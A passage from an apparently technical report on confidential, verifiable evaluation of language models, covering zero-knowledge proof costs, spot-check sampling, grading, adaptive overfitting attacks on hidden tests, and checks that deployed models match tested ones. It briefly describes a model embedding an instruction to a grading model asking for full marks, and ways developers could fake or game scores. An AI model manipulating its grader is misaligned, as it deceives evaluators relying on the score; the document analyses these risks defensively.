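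*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes an approach that takes less computation. If the parties already have a way to run the model without giving it the questions in readable form, they can add a few extra tokens of computation and use them to verify the run. They still have to do the computation for the private run itself.

When the weights are public, an evaluator needs to hide only the questions. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a protocol for this case. A user can run Llama 2-70B on somebody else's computer with 179 megabytes of local storage instead of 140 gigabytes. This would help an evaluator that can't afford its own GPUs, but it doesn't protect a proprietary model.

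The developer and evaluator could also run the proving software inside an enclave. The enclave would keep the weights and questions secret, and the proof would show that the score was correct. An attacker with a stolen attestation key could still obtain the secrets, but couldn't invent a score, because anyone could check the proof without relying on the chip. However, the test would take as long as generating the proof, plus the enclave's overhead.

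### Proofs of evaluations and audits

zkCNN, an early system that Liu, Xie and Zhang presented in 2021, could prove both single predictions and a classifier's accuracy. Weng and colleagues classify it as interactive and note that it hides the model's weights but not the test data. According to Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, it could not prove softmax, which modern language models use in every layer.

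South and colleagues extended proofs of evaluation to many kinds of model. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues applied proofs to training as well. In their system, the developer commits to the training data and proves that training on it produced the committed weights. An auditor can then request any calculation on the data or the weights, and the developer returns the result with a proof.

| Source | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
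|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Small digit classifier, 3,600 weights, one image | 0.3 s | 21 KB | 0.02 s |
| South and colleagues | Image generator, 1.07 million weights, one image | 142 s | 1.9 MB | 0.42 s |
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 weights, one token | 2,781 s | 0.7 MB | 2.69 s |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | MobileNet v2 image classifier, one training step | 47.5–328 s | 9 KB | 0.01 s |
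| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Film recommender, one training step | 3–24 s | 4.6 KB | 0.006 s |

The image generator has four times as many weights as nanoGPT, but its proof took about a twentieth of the time. South and colleagues found that proving time depends on how many operations the model performs, and nanoGPT performs more of them per weight. At 46 minutes per token, proving 1,000 one-token answers from nanoGPT would have taken 32 days, and the model in the standard job has 32,000 times as many weights.

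The audits by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues cost less than one might expect from these times. One audit estimated how highly the recommender ranked a film compared with the others. An estimate accurate to within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, while one accurate to within 1 point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. Comparing every image in a small training set with a copyright holder's image cost $108, or about 10 cents per image. An audit that trained the recommender twice to see how a change affected it cost $8,456.

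An evaluator could adapt the copyright audit to look for test questions in the training data, which an ordinary proof of a score can't do. But the training set in the $108 audit had only 1,020 images, while a language model is trained on billions of pages of text. The method also can't detect manipulation of the training data that happened before the developer committed to it.

### Present costs for language models

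Proofs for language models have become much faster since 2024, but the published figures don't all measure the same thing. The 2024 system zkLLM is a common reference point. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through LLaMA-2-13B, plus 986 seconds to make commitments. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports 388 seconds for the 7-billion-weight version, with a 183-kilobyte proof that takes 2.4 seconds to check.

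These times may not cover a complete proof. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) say that zkLLM covers only some components, such as softmax, and that zkGPT is a partial implementation for a single token. More than half of the team works for Lagrange Labs and is promoting a competing system, so it stands to gain from this comparison. If the criticism is right, proving a full pass with zkLLM would take longer than 388 seconds.

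Qu and colleagues report that zkGPT is 185 times faster than ZKML, a general-purpose system from 2024. *ZKTorch* (2025) is also general-purpose and compiles models into proofs automatically. *DiFR* reports that ZKTorch takes 2,646 seconds per token for LLaMA-2-7B, nearly seven times the zkLLM figure. ZKTorch's generality probably explains part of the difference, and zkLLM's narrower coverage may explain some of the rest.

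DeepProve certifies a finished answer as a whole, whereas long answers used to need a separate proof for every token. A language model's calculation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so one pass over the question and the completed answer gives the model's choice at every position. The proof then only has to show that each token in the answer matches that choice. Gailly and colleagues report proving 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 86 for one of Google's newer Gemma 3 models. They reached 1,855 tokens a minute by spreading the work across many machines. Checking a proof takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds.

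*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) likewise makes one proof for an entire transcript. Proving a real session with a coding assistant took 100 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.28 seconds.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving training, includes the most recent measurements of larger models. Its proofs for a 512-token text took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, an 8.3-fold increase in time for a 104-fold increase in size. For models with one to two billion weights, proving the matrix products with the weights took only 4 to 6 seconds. Softmax took 56 to 64 per cent of the time because it works on a table that compares every token with every other. The figures cover a selected set of operations, so a complete proof could take longer.

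*NanoZK* (2026) divides the proof by layer so that many machines can work on it at once. Hashes link each layer's output to the next layer's input, and each layer's proof is about 7 kilobytes. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company review of the published numbers, notes that the tests of complete layers stopped at a width of 128 numbers per token, compared with 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B. In separate tests of the attention step, which contains the softmax, raising the width from 16 to 256 increased the time from 0.9 to 184 seconds. NanoZK's small proofs are therefore weak evidence of how long proving an 8-billion-weight model would take.

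| System | Model | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-13B | 803 s per pass, plus 986 s for commitments |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s per pass |
| ZKTorch | LLaMA-2-7B | 2,646 s per token |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 174 tokens per minute |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion weights | 131 s per 512-token text, selected operations |

Some researchers still consider these methods impractical. Bicakci calls proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer from LLaMA-2-13B would need 23 days for commitments and 18 for proofs. This estimate is probably too high for a test, because the developer commits to its weights only once and one proof can now cover a whole answer. It also concerns a service that answers customers all day, whereas a test happens once and its proofs can take longer. *Show Me You Comply... Without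 Showing Me Anything* (2025) similarly recommends full proofs for occasional audits whose evidence must rest on cryptography alone, and sampling or enclaves for heavy traffic.

### The cost of the standard job

The standard job's model is slightly larger than the Llama-2-7B model in the zkLLM test. At 388 seconds per question, proving 1,000 one-token answers would take about four and a half days. The proofs would fill 183 megabytes, and checking them would take about 40 minutes. Proving the same answers with ZKTorch would take about 31 days.

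For 200-token answers, the result depends on whether the developer can prove a whole answer at once.

| | One-token answers | 200-token answers, one proof per token | 200-token answers, one proof per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM's speed | 4.5 days | 2.5 years | about 4.5 days |
| ZKTorch's speed | 31 days | 17 years | not measured |
| zkLLMPoT's speed, selected operations | at most 29 hours | not applicable | about 29 hours |

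The last column assumes that zkLLM's time for one pass is also enough for a 500-token text. The zkLLMPoT figures come from interpolating between its smallest and largest models, which gives about 105 seconds for 8 billion weights.

One GPU would therefore need between a day and a month for a multiple-choice test. At an assumed $2 an hour, four and a half days would cost about $220, compared with 30 cents for the enclave. With 100 GPUs, the same work would take just over an hour. This is affordable for an important test. None of these studies has shown a complete, non-interactive proof of a whole benchmark score for a model of this size, and that is a harder problem than the cost.

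The proof also applies to the whole-number version of the model. As with encrypted computation, the parties should compare this version with the ordinary one on a public test. Image classifiers lost 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points of accuracy when Waiwitlikhit and colleagues trained them with whole numbers, but the loss could differ for a large language model.

### Proving only a sample

The developer can save most of this work by proving only a random sample of its answers. It first runs the whole-number version of the model on all 1,000 questions, without making proofs, and commits to the answers. The evaluator then draws 60 questions at random, and the developer proves its answers to those. The evaluator grades all 1,000 answers but rejects the score if any proof fails.

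Suppose the developer replaced 50 of the model's wrong answers with correct ones, which would raise the score from 73.1 to 78.1 per cent. Each false answer has a 94 per cent chance of staying out of the sample. With m false answers among n, and k proofs, the chance of catching at least one is approximately

$$P \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)^{m}$$

For m = 50, n = 1,000 and k = 60, this is 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95 per cent. At zkLLM's speed, the 60 proofs would take six and a half hours, compared with four and a half days for all 1,000.

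Grading only the 60 proven answers would be much less informative, since their average would have a standard error of 5.7 points. The sample lets the evaluator use all 1,000 answers and still have good evidence that the developer falsified fewer than 50. But it is weaker against small frauds:

| False answers | Possible gain in score | Caught with 60 proofs | Caught with 260 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
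| 1 | 0.1 points | 6% | 26% |
| 10 | 1 point | 46% | 95% |
| 20 | 2 points | 71% | more than 99% |
| 50 | 5 points | 95% | almost certain |

Sixty proofs are therefore enough if only a large error would matter. But with that few, a developer that needs one more point to pass a threshold could give ten false answers and have a better than even chance of not being caught. In such a case, the evaluator could ask for 260 proofs, which would take about 28 hours at the same speed.

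The developer must not be able to influence the sample. If the parties derived the 60 numbers from a hash of the developer's commitment, the developer could keep changing the salt until the sample missed all 50 false answers. This would take about 22 attempts on average and a fraction of a second. The evaluator or a public source of random bits should supply the numbers after the developer has committed to its answers. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use such a public source to fix the order of the training data.

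A missing proof has to count as a failed one. Otherwise, a developer could withhold the proof and blame a software fault whenever the sample included a false answer. The register of runs should also record rejected attempts, because a developer that cheats in the same way 20 times would expect to go undetected about once.

Even 1,000 valid proofs would not reveal that a developer had trained a model to do well on the test. South and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would pass every check in their system and could still be bad at everything else.

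*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* samples the calculation behind a single answer. The developer commits to all the intermediate numbers in the calculation, and the checker examines a randomly chosen path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12.4 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to make a zkLLM proof. However, the checker has to see the weights along the path. These weights, and the data tying them to the commitment, make up about half of the 3.4-megabyte proof. Checking one path for each of the 1,000 answers could expose more than a gigabyte of weights if the paths didn't overlap, so this method is unsuitable when the weights must stay secret.

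## Grading the answers and releasing the result without leaking the secrets

The person or program that grades the answers after a confidential run sees those answers and usually the questions. The grades can also reveal information about the model and the test.

### Where to grade

Exact matching is the easiest kind of grading to keep inside the protected environment, because a short program can compare each answer with the reference answer and release only the total. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes a benchmark built for exact matching, made up of unpublished mathematics problems commissioned by the research organisation Epoch AI. The solutions are large numbers or symbolic expressions that a script can check, and the problems are designed so that a guess has less than a 1 per cent chance of being correct.

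Automatic checks can also reject correct work. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 problems in open-source software, and hidden tests check the results. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses another one fails.

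For some mathematics, an evaluator can grade answers without reference answers by using a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom ask models to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures in the proof assistant Lean. Nobody knows the answers, so the evaluator has none that could leak.

Grading most written answers takes judgement, which a second language model can supply. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons. Several specialised models decide whether each response breaks the benchmark's rules, and people rate a small percentage of responses to check the models' decisions. In the standard job, a grading model with 8 billion weights would need another 16 gigabytes of memory. Reading 700 tokens per answer, including the question and the grading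 rules, would more than double the arithmetic. The extra work would cost well under a dollar in an enclave but could add a day or two to a multi-party computation.

Grading models make mistakes that an average can hide. Suppose the grader passes a share a of the wrong answers and fails a share b of the right ones. A true score S then becomes

$$S' = (1-b)\,S + a\,(1-S)$$

If a grading model marks 10 per cent of wrong answers right and 5 per cent of right answers wrong, a score of 73.1 per cent falls to 72.1, while a weaker model's score rises from 40 to 44 per cent. The gap between the two models shrinks by 15 per cent. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* warns that a grading model can systematically misclassify refusals and recommends spot checks by people. A dishonest developer could also have its model add an instruction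 to the grader, such as a request for full marks, which a human reader would notice.

Human graders can judge answers that no script can, but they are slow, and each added grader could leak the test. In a trial of AI systems on ten hard mathematics problems, two or three referees reviewed each question and chose among four grades, according to the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the review took two intensive days and that some proofs fell between grades. For the standard job, two people spending three minutes on each answer would need 100 hours.

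| Grading method | Who sees the answers | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match inside | Nobody | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form |
| Grading model inside | Nobody | Systematic misjudgements, manipulation by the answer |
| People outside | Every grader | Borderline cases, fatigue |
| Grading model inside, people check 100 answers | A few graders, a tenth of the answers | Rare errors that the sample misses |

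The last arrangement is a good default for written answers. If people disagree with the grading model on 5 of 100 randomly chosen answers, its error rate is about 5 per cent, with a standard error of 2.2 points. For a very sensitive test, the evaluator's own staff can check the grades.

### Keeping the answers for a second grading

Graders need to be able to regrade answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two faults found in January 2026 among the benchmark's hardest problems. One was in the grading program, so Epoch AI only had to regrade the stored answers. The other was in a problem's wording, so Epoch AI had to rerun that problem on every model that had scored over 10 per cent.

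A confidential test makes both repairs harder. An enclave loses its memory when it shuts down, and a new run needs the developer's consent and the original weights. So before shutting down, the enclave should export the answers in encrypted form and include their hash in its final attestation. The developer and the evaluator could each hold one share of the key, so neither can decrypt the answers alone. They could then regrade the answers in a new enclave.

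### What the evaluator can learn about the model

The more detail the evaluator receives, the more it can find out about the model.

| Output of the standard job | Size | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Score | under 10 bits | Overall ability |
| Right or wrong for each question | 125 bytes | Ability by topic |
| 200-token answers | about 400 kilobytes | Style and knowledge; training material for an imitation |
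| Probabilities of all possible tokens | about 51 gigabytes | Width of the model and part of its last layer |

Work on model extraction (attempts to copy a model from its outputs) describes two main dangers. One is imitation, where a rival trains its own model on the answers. If the model is already on sale, a thousand answers add little to what any paying customer can collect. They matter more if the model is unreleased, or if the evaluator is testing a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests.

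The other danger is the exact recovery of parts of the model from token probabilities, for which Bucknall and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Carlini and others. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of numbers v by a matrix U to get a score for every possible next token:

$$z = U v$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, v has 4,096 entries and z has about 128,000, but every list z lies in the same 4,096-dimensional space. With a few more than 4,096 complete lists, the evaluator can calculate the model's width of 4,096 and recover U up to an unknown change of coordinates. The standard job would supply 200,000 lists.

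The evaluator can still benefit from the precision of these probabilities without seeing them, because the enclave can average them and release only the result. Suppose the model has a 95 per cent chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly and a 51.2 per cent chance on each of the other 500. Averaging the probabilities gives a standard error of 0.7 points, compared with 1.4 points from sampling one answer per question.

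Response times can also reveal information about a model. If a GPU can read 3 terabytes of memory a second, a model that writes a token every 5 milliseconds can't be reading more than 15 gigabytes of weights per token. An unusually long wait may show that the model reasoned at length before answering. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers guard their sampling procedures, including methods of spending extra computation on an answer.

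A developer can reasonably set these limits:

- The enclave releases all the results together, at a time fixed in advance.
- The evaluator receives final answers but no hidden reasoning.
- Token probabilities stay inside, or come out only for the options of a multiple-choice question.
- The agreement limits the total number of tokens and forbids training on them.

The limit on probabilities is effective because four scores per question span at most four dimensions, which says nothing about a width of 4,096.

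### What repeated scores tell the developer

A single exact score carries at most log₂(1,001), or about 10 bits, so it can't reveal the questions. But a developer that receives many scores can use them to fit its models to the test without seeing it.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated a training set and a hidden test set, each with 10,000 examples, 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50 per cent accuracy. An imaginary analyst kept the attributes that seemed to match the labels in both sets. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes appeared to be over 63 per cent accurate on both sets, but it would do no better than chance on fresh data.

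Their remedy, called Thresholdout, compares the training score with the hidden score. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the analyst receives the hidden score with random noise added, and each such answer uses part of a fixed budget. In the same experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false gain. An evaluator could use this method by giving developers a public practice set to stand in for the training data.

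Dwork and colleagues also give a counting argument. If the analyst has received k bits about the hidden data, those bits can take at most 2ᵏ values, so they can lead to at most 2ᵏ different next models. If a model chosen in advance would get a misleading score with probability β, a model chosen using those bits would get one with probability at most 2ᵏβ.

Applied to a test with n questions, this argument limits how far a score can stray from the model's true ability. Suppose each of t earlier runs released one of v possible results. With at least 95 per cent probability, the error of the next score is at most

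$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{t\ln v + \ln 40}{2n}}$$

For 1,000 questions and no earlier runs, τ is 4.3 percentage points, which is wider than the usual margin of 2.7 points because it relies on fewer assumptions.

| Result released after each run | Possible values | Limit after 1 earlier run | Limit after 10 earlier runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 1,001 | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Whole percentage | 101 | 6.4 points | 15.8 points |
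| One of five grades | 5 | 5.1 points | 9.9 points |
| Pass or fail | 2 | 4.7 points | 7.3 points |

These are worst cases that most developers would not come close to. Ghosh and colleagues report overall results in five grades, from Poor to Excellent. They chose the grades so that non-experts could understand them, but coarse grades also release less information.

### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) examines the leaderboards of Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, where entrants could submit many times and saw an almost exact score each time. The paper describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. The entrant submits random answers to a set of yes-or-no questions many times, keeps the submissions that scored above 50 per cent, and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each kept submission agrees with the hidden answers slightly more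 often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 100 random submissions on 1,000 questions would yield a final score of about 57 per cent.

The Ladder releases a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Up to constants, after k submissions on n questions, the worst possible errors grow as

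$$\text{Kaggle's board: } \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{Ladder: } \left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

In a practical version of the Ladder, the margin by which a new model must beat the previous best depends on how much their answers differ. If the two models get different marks on 100 of 1,000 questions, the margin is about one point, so the new model would have to score above 74.1 to replace a best score of 73.1 on the leaderboard.

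Blum and Hardt tested the practical version of the Ladder against their attack on 4,000 hidden labels. The Kaggle board gave a strongly biased score, while the Ladder's bias stayed within the range expected from chance. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original board, so honest entrants would have lost little.

Rounding the scores to whole percentages wouldn't stop the attack, which still works if each published score is off by up to 1/√n, or 3.2 points for 1,000 questions. Blum and Hardt conclude that the precision of the score matters less than the size of the margin, which determines how often a new score appears.

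### Whether this applies when the questions are hidden

The attack is still possible in a confidential test, where the developer sees neither the questions nor the answers, although Kaggle's entrants could see the questions. The developer's code could calculate a random-looking yes or no from the text of each question, using a different rule in each run. After enough runs, the developer could submit a model that takes a majority vote among the successful rules. That model would score higher on the secret questions even though nobody at the company had read them. The code needs only simple arithmetic, which an allow-list would permit. The theorems apply to any function from questions to answers, so they cover this case too.

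A developer is more likely to submit slightly different versions of a real model and keep whichever scores best. Hiding the questions makes this less efficient, because the developer can't see which ones the model got wrong or write training examples that resemble them. The evaluator must also approve each run, so nobody can submit thousands of versions.

However, the theorems cover only what the developer learns through the scores, not questions that leak by another route, such as a broken enclave. They also assume that the questions are a random sample from the subject of interest, so a badly chosen test can mislead even on its first use.

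### Limiting what the scores reveal

The most effective measure is to limit the number of runs. With two runs a year, for example, the developer gets too little feedback for a sustained attack, and the evaluator can still test a major new version. The limit should apply to the whole company, because a developer with several subsidiaries could otherwise use a separate allowance for each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one entrant controls M accounts, the Ladder needs about M times as many questions for the same accuracy.

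The evaluator can also withhold the score until the developer has committed to the version it will sell, so that the developer can't use the score to adjust that version. Delay doesn't suit a test meant to find dangerous behaviour before release, because the developer needs the warning early. A pass or fail, or a description of the problem that doesn't reveal the questions, may be enough.

The evaluator can withhold scores and still keep a complete register of runs by recording a commitment to each hidden score. When it retires the test, it opens the commitments, and everyone can see how many attempts each developer needed.

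Fresh questions remove the advantage gained from earlier scores. The evaluator might replace 200 of the 1,000 questions before each round and compare the model's scores on the old and new questions. If the two groups are equally difficult, a model that scores 80 per cent on the old questions and 70 per cent on the new ones has a gap of nearly three standard errors. The score on the 200 new questions alone has a standard error of about 3 points, so this check can detect only large differences.

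### Errors in tests that few people can read

All these measures protect the test from the developer, but they also keep out people who might notice mistakes in it. Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem before the benchmark's release, for example, yet second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* later reported known uncorrected errors in 2 per cent of problems and, to be cautious, assumed an error rate of 10 per cent.

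Both figures were far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the June update addressed errors in 42 per cent. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, of which 12 are public. The benchmark had grown since the first sample, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the earlier human reviewers had probably missed most of the errors.

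Errors in a test's reference answers usually lower scores. If 10 per cent of the reference answers are wrong, a model that can solve 81.2 per cent of the questions will score about 73.1 per cent. In a test for dangerous abilities, this would make a model look safer than it is.

Public tests have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified had been public since August 2024, and three experts had reviewed each of its tasks. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4 per cent of the tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions, which is about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole set.

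OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Its automated review had judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and its engineers 249. OpenAI estimates the true share at about 30 per cent.

Publishing a test lets people with no connection to its owner look for errors, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find them quickly. A secret test needs a substitute for this outside review.

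A neutral reviewer is the closest substitute. The reviewer could read the questions in a secure room, with the hash tree as evidence that the evaluator hasn't swapped them. One reviewer isn't enough. If each notices half the faults, independently of the others, three will find 87.5 per cent between them. In practice they'll find fewer, since some faults are hard for everyone to see.

The reviewer should also see the models' answers. Both of OpenAI's audits used failed attempts to find suspicious tasks, because when a strong model repeatedly fails a question, the model may be right and the grading wrong. This is another reason to keep the encrypted answers. An AI reviewer can help find these tasks, but the evaluator should run it on its own machines or in an enclave so that the questions don't reach another developer's servers.

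The evaluator can also publish the 50 random questions used in the spot check, so that more people than one expert can read them. The evaluator then has to replace these questions, because they can't count in later tests.

When the evaluator stops using a test, it can publish all the questions, reference answers and salts so that anyone can check that they match the original commitment. Researchers can then correct the old scores. For tests on weapons or cyberattacks, the evaluator would have to release the material to an accredited body instead.

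The grading rules can be public from the beginning. Epoch AI publishes its code and the full instructions it gives models on FrontierMath, including the token limit and the answer format. Outsiders can find some faults from these alone, such as a time limit too short for a correct solution. An evaluator that fears developers will optimise for the rules could commit to them before the test and publish them when it ends.

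These remedies address much of the objection, but they cost money. An evaluator that can't pay for repeated expert review shouldn't rely on a secret test for important decisions.

### What a confidential score report should contain

Readers of the report can't inspect the questions, so they need to know how the evaluator made and checked them. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends that evaluators who withhold a dataset describe how they created and validated it, and perhaps include invented examples. It also recommends different reports for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer.

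For the standard job, a public report might contain the following:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Knowledge of laboratory safety among ordinary users |
| Items | 1,000 questions in English, written in 2026; root of the hash tree |
| Review | Three outside experts; 14 questions corrected before the test |
| Model | Version identifier and the commitment c_M |
| Settings | Instructions, 200-token limit, one attempt, most probable token at each step |
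| Grading | Hash of the grading model; people checked 100 answers and disagreed on 5 |
| Result | 73.1 per cent; 95 per cent confidence interval 70.3 to 75.8 |
| Failures | No unanswered questions |
| Earlier runs | One by this developer, with the score sealed until the test retires |
| Evidence | Attestation report or zero-knowledge proof covering the score and all the hashes |
| Interests | Who paid for the test, and who has seen the questions |

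The confidence interval shows how much the score might change with a different set of similar questions. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada gives the example of 83 correct answers out of 100, for which the interval runs from 74 to 89 per cent. Two models that score 83 and 87 on such a test may be equally good. The interval doesn't account for errors in the reference answers or the grading, so the report has to list those separately.

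Technical failures can change a score considerably. When Epoch AI tested a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath, the connection failed repeatedly on 21 of 290 problems, and Epoch AI marked them all as incorrect. These were 7 per cent of the problems and the model scored 10 per cent, so the failures could have made a large difference. Epoch AI published the number of failures next to the score, which let readers take them into account.

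The entry on interests matters because a developer may have access to a test that is kept secret from the public. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about this arrangement. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. An evaluator should refuse such a condition, or at least say in the report that somebody else controls what it may disclose.

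An attestation or a proof can cover the hashes, the settings, the number of failures and the score, but it can't confirm the evaluator's descriptions of the review, the human checks or its own interests. The evaluator has to sign those statements itself, and the report should make clear which parts rest only on the evaluator's word.

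## Checking that the tested model is the one in use

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a freely available model, and advertised a rating of 1417 on Chatbot Arena. The announcement, quoted in Willison's *llama 4*, credits the rating to an "experimental chat version". LMArena later said that Meta had customised this version to please human voters and should have made that clearer (Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a post quoted in TechEdt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

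Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions. But readers were not told that the rating, though correct for the tested model, did not apply to the one they could download. A published hash of the tested weights would have exposed the difference, but customers of a proprietary model have no file to compare with it.

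### Ordinary causes of difference

A live service can also differ from the tested model without any intent to deceive. Many providers quantize the weights, which means storing them in fewer bits to save memory. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of going from 16 bits to 8. Llama-3-70B's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell only from 78.17 to 77.84 per cent, but the smaller Llama-3-8B's score on mathematics problems fell from 20.4 to 15.2 per cent.

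The system prompt, the instructions that the service places before each user's message, can change while the weights stay the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the prompts of xAI's Grok. Developers also add or adjust safety filters, which may block an answer the model has already written. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that developers may modify a model after users find new ways around its safety training, even though many developers sell access to fixed, numbered versions.

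Some changes are accidental. Chauvin and colleagues cite bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks and at their peak affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Companies that host another developer's model may also run it badly. *DiFR* reports that some vendors' services for the open model Kimi K2 matched the reference version's tool use by only 61 to 72 per cent.

### Attested deployment

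The most direct way to link a score to a service is to run the service in an enclave too, and have it report the same weight hash as the test. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the serving enclave downloads the signed audit record from the public log, then hashes the weights that the developer loads and stops if the hash doesn't match the record. The signed statement that comes with each answer also covers the user's prompt and the audit result.

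*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) extends the check to the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and to the model's configuration. The attested software contains the expected hashes of all these files and won't start the model if any file doesn't match. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses the result for every answer, so customers don't wait for the enclave to reread gigabytes of weights.

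Cai and colleagues found that an enclave on an H100 slowed Llama-3-8B by 15 per cent with one request at a time and by 3 per cent with 64 at a time. Adoption of enclaves is the larger obstacle. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) note in *IMMACULATE* that services on Google's or Amazon's own AI chips would need a costly redesign.

A hash comparison has practically no chance of accepting the wrong file, but someone who can forge attestation reports can defeat it. It also covers only the answers that carry a valid report, so a provider could keep a few enclaves for customers who check and serve everyone else from ordinary machines. Any change to the weights, even a harmless one, changes the hash, so the evaluator then has to repeat the test or accept evidence that the change doesn't matter.

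### Why identical weights can give different text

The other methods examine what the service computes or outputs, and even an honest service doesn't always give the same output for the same input. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. With three digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

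A GPU adds thousands of numbers for each result, in an order that depends on how many requests it is processing together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at the company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that a GPU's routines can give identical results each time they process the same group of requests, but slightly different results when the group's size changes. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that the same model also gave different outputs when run on one, two, four and eight GPUs.

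These errors usually have no effect, because one token is clearly more probable than the others. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny error can change the choice, and all the later text builds on that choice. In tests reported in *LLM-42* (2026), two runs usually agreed for hundreds of tokens before they diverged. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token, and produced 80 different texts. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to commercial services under the same rule, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

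Developers can remove much of this variation. *CoRun* (2026), for example, pads each group of requests to a repeatable size. If the service and the checker also used the same hardware and software, the checker could regenerate an answer and require an exact match. But a model tested on an NVIDIA enclave may run on different chips when customers use it, so most checks must allow for harmless differences.

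### Proofs demanded at random

Guo and colleagues design a proof that tolerates rounding differences. The developer commits to a full-precision version of its model and, while serving customers, to the scores used to choose each token. An auditor sends questions that look like ordinary traffic and asks for a proof only after receiving the answer. Without revealing the weights, the proof shows how far the service's scores are from those of the full-precision model when both are given the same tokens. Rounding produces small, stable distances, while a different model shifts them and heavier compression makes them vary more.

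Suppose a service cheats on a share α of its requests, and a proof exposes a share d of the false answers. To keep the chance of missing the fraud below η, the auditor needs

$$N = \frac{\ln \eta}{\ln(1-\alpha d)}$$

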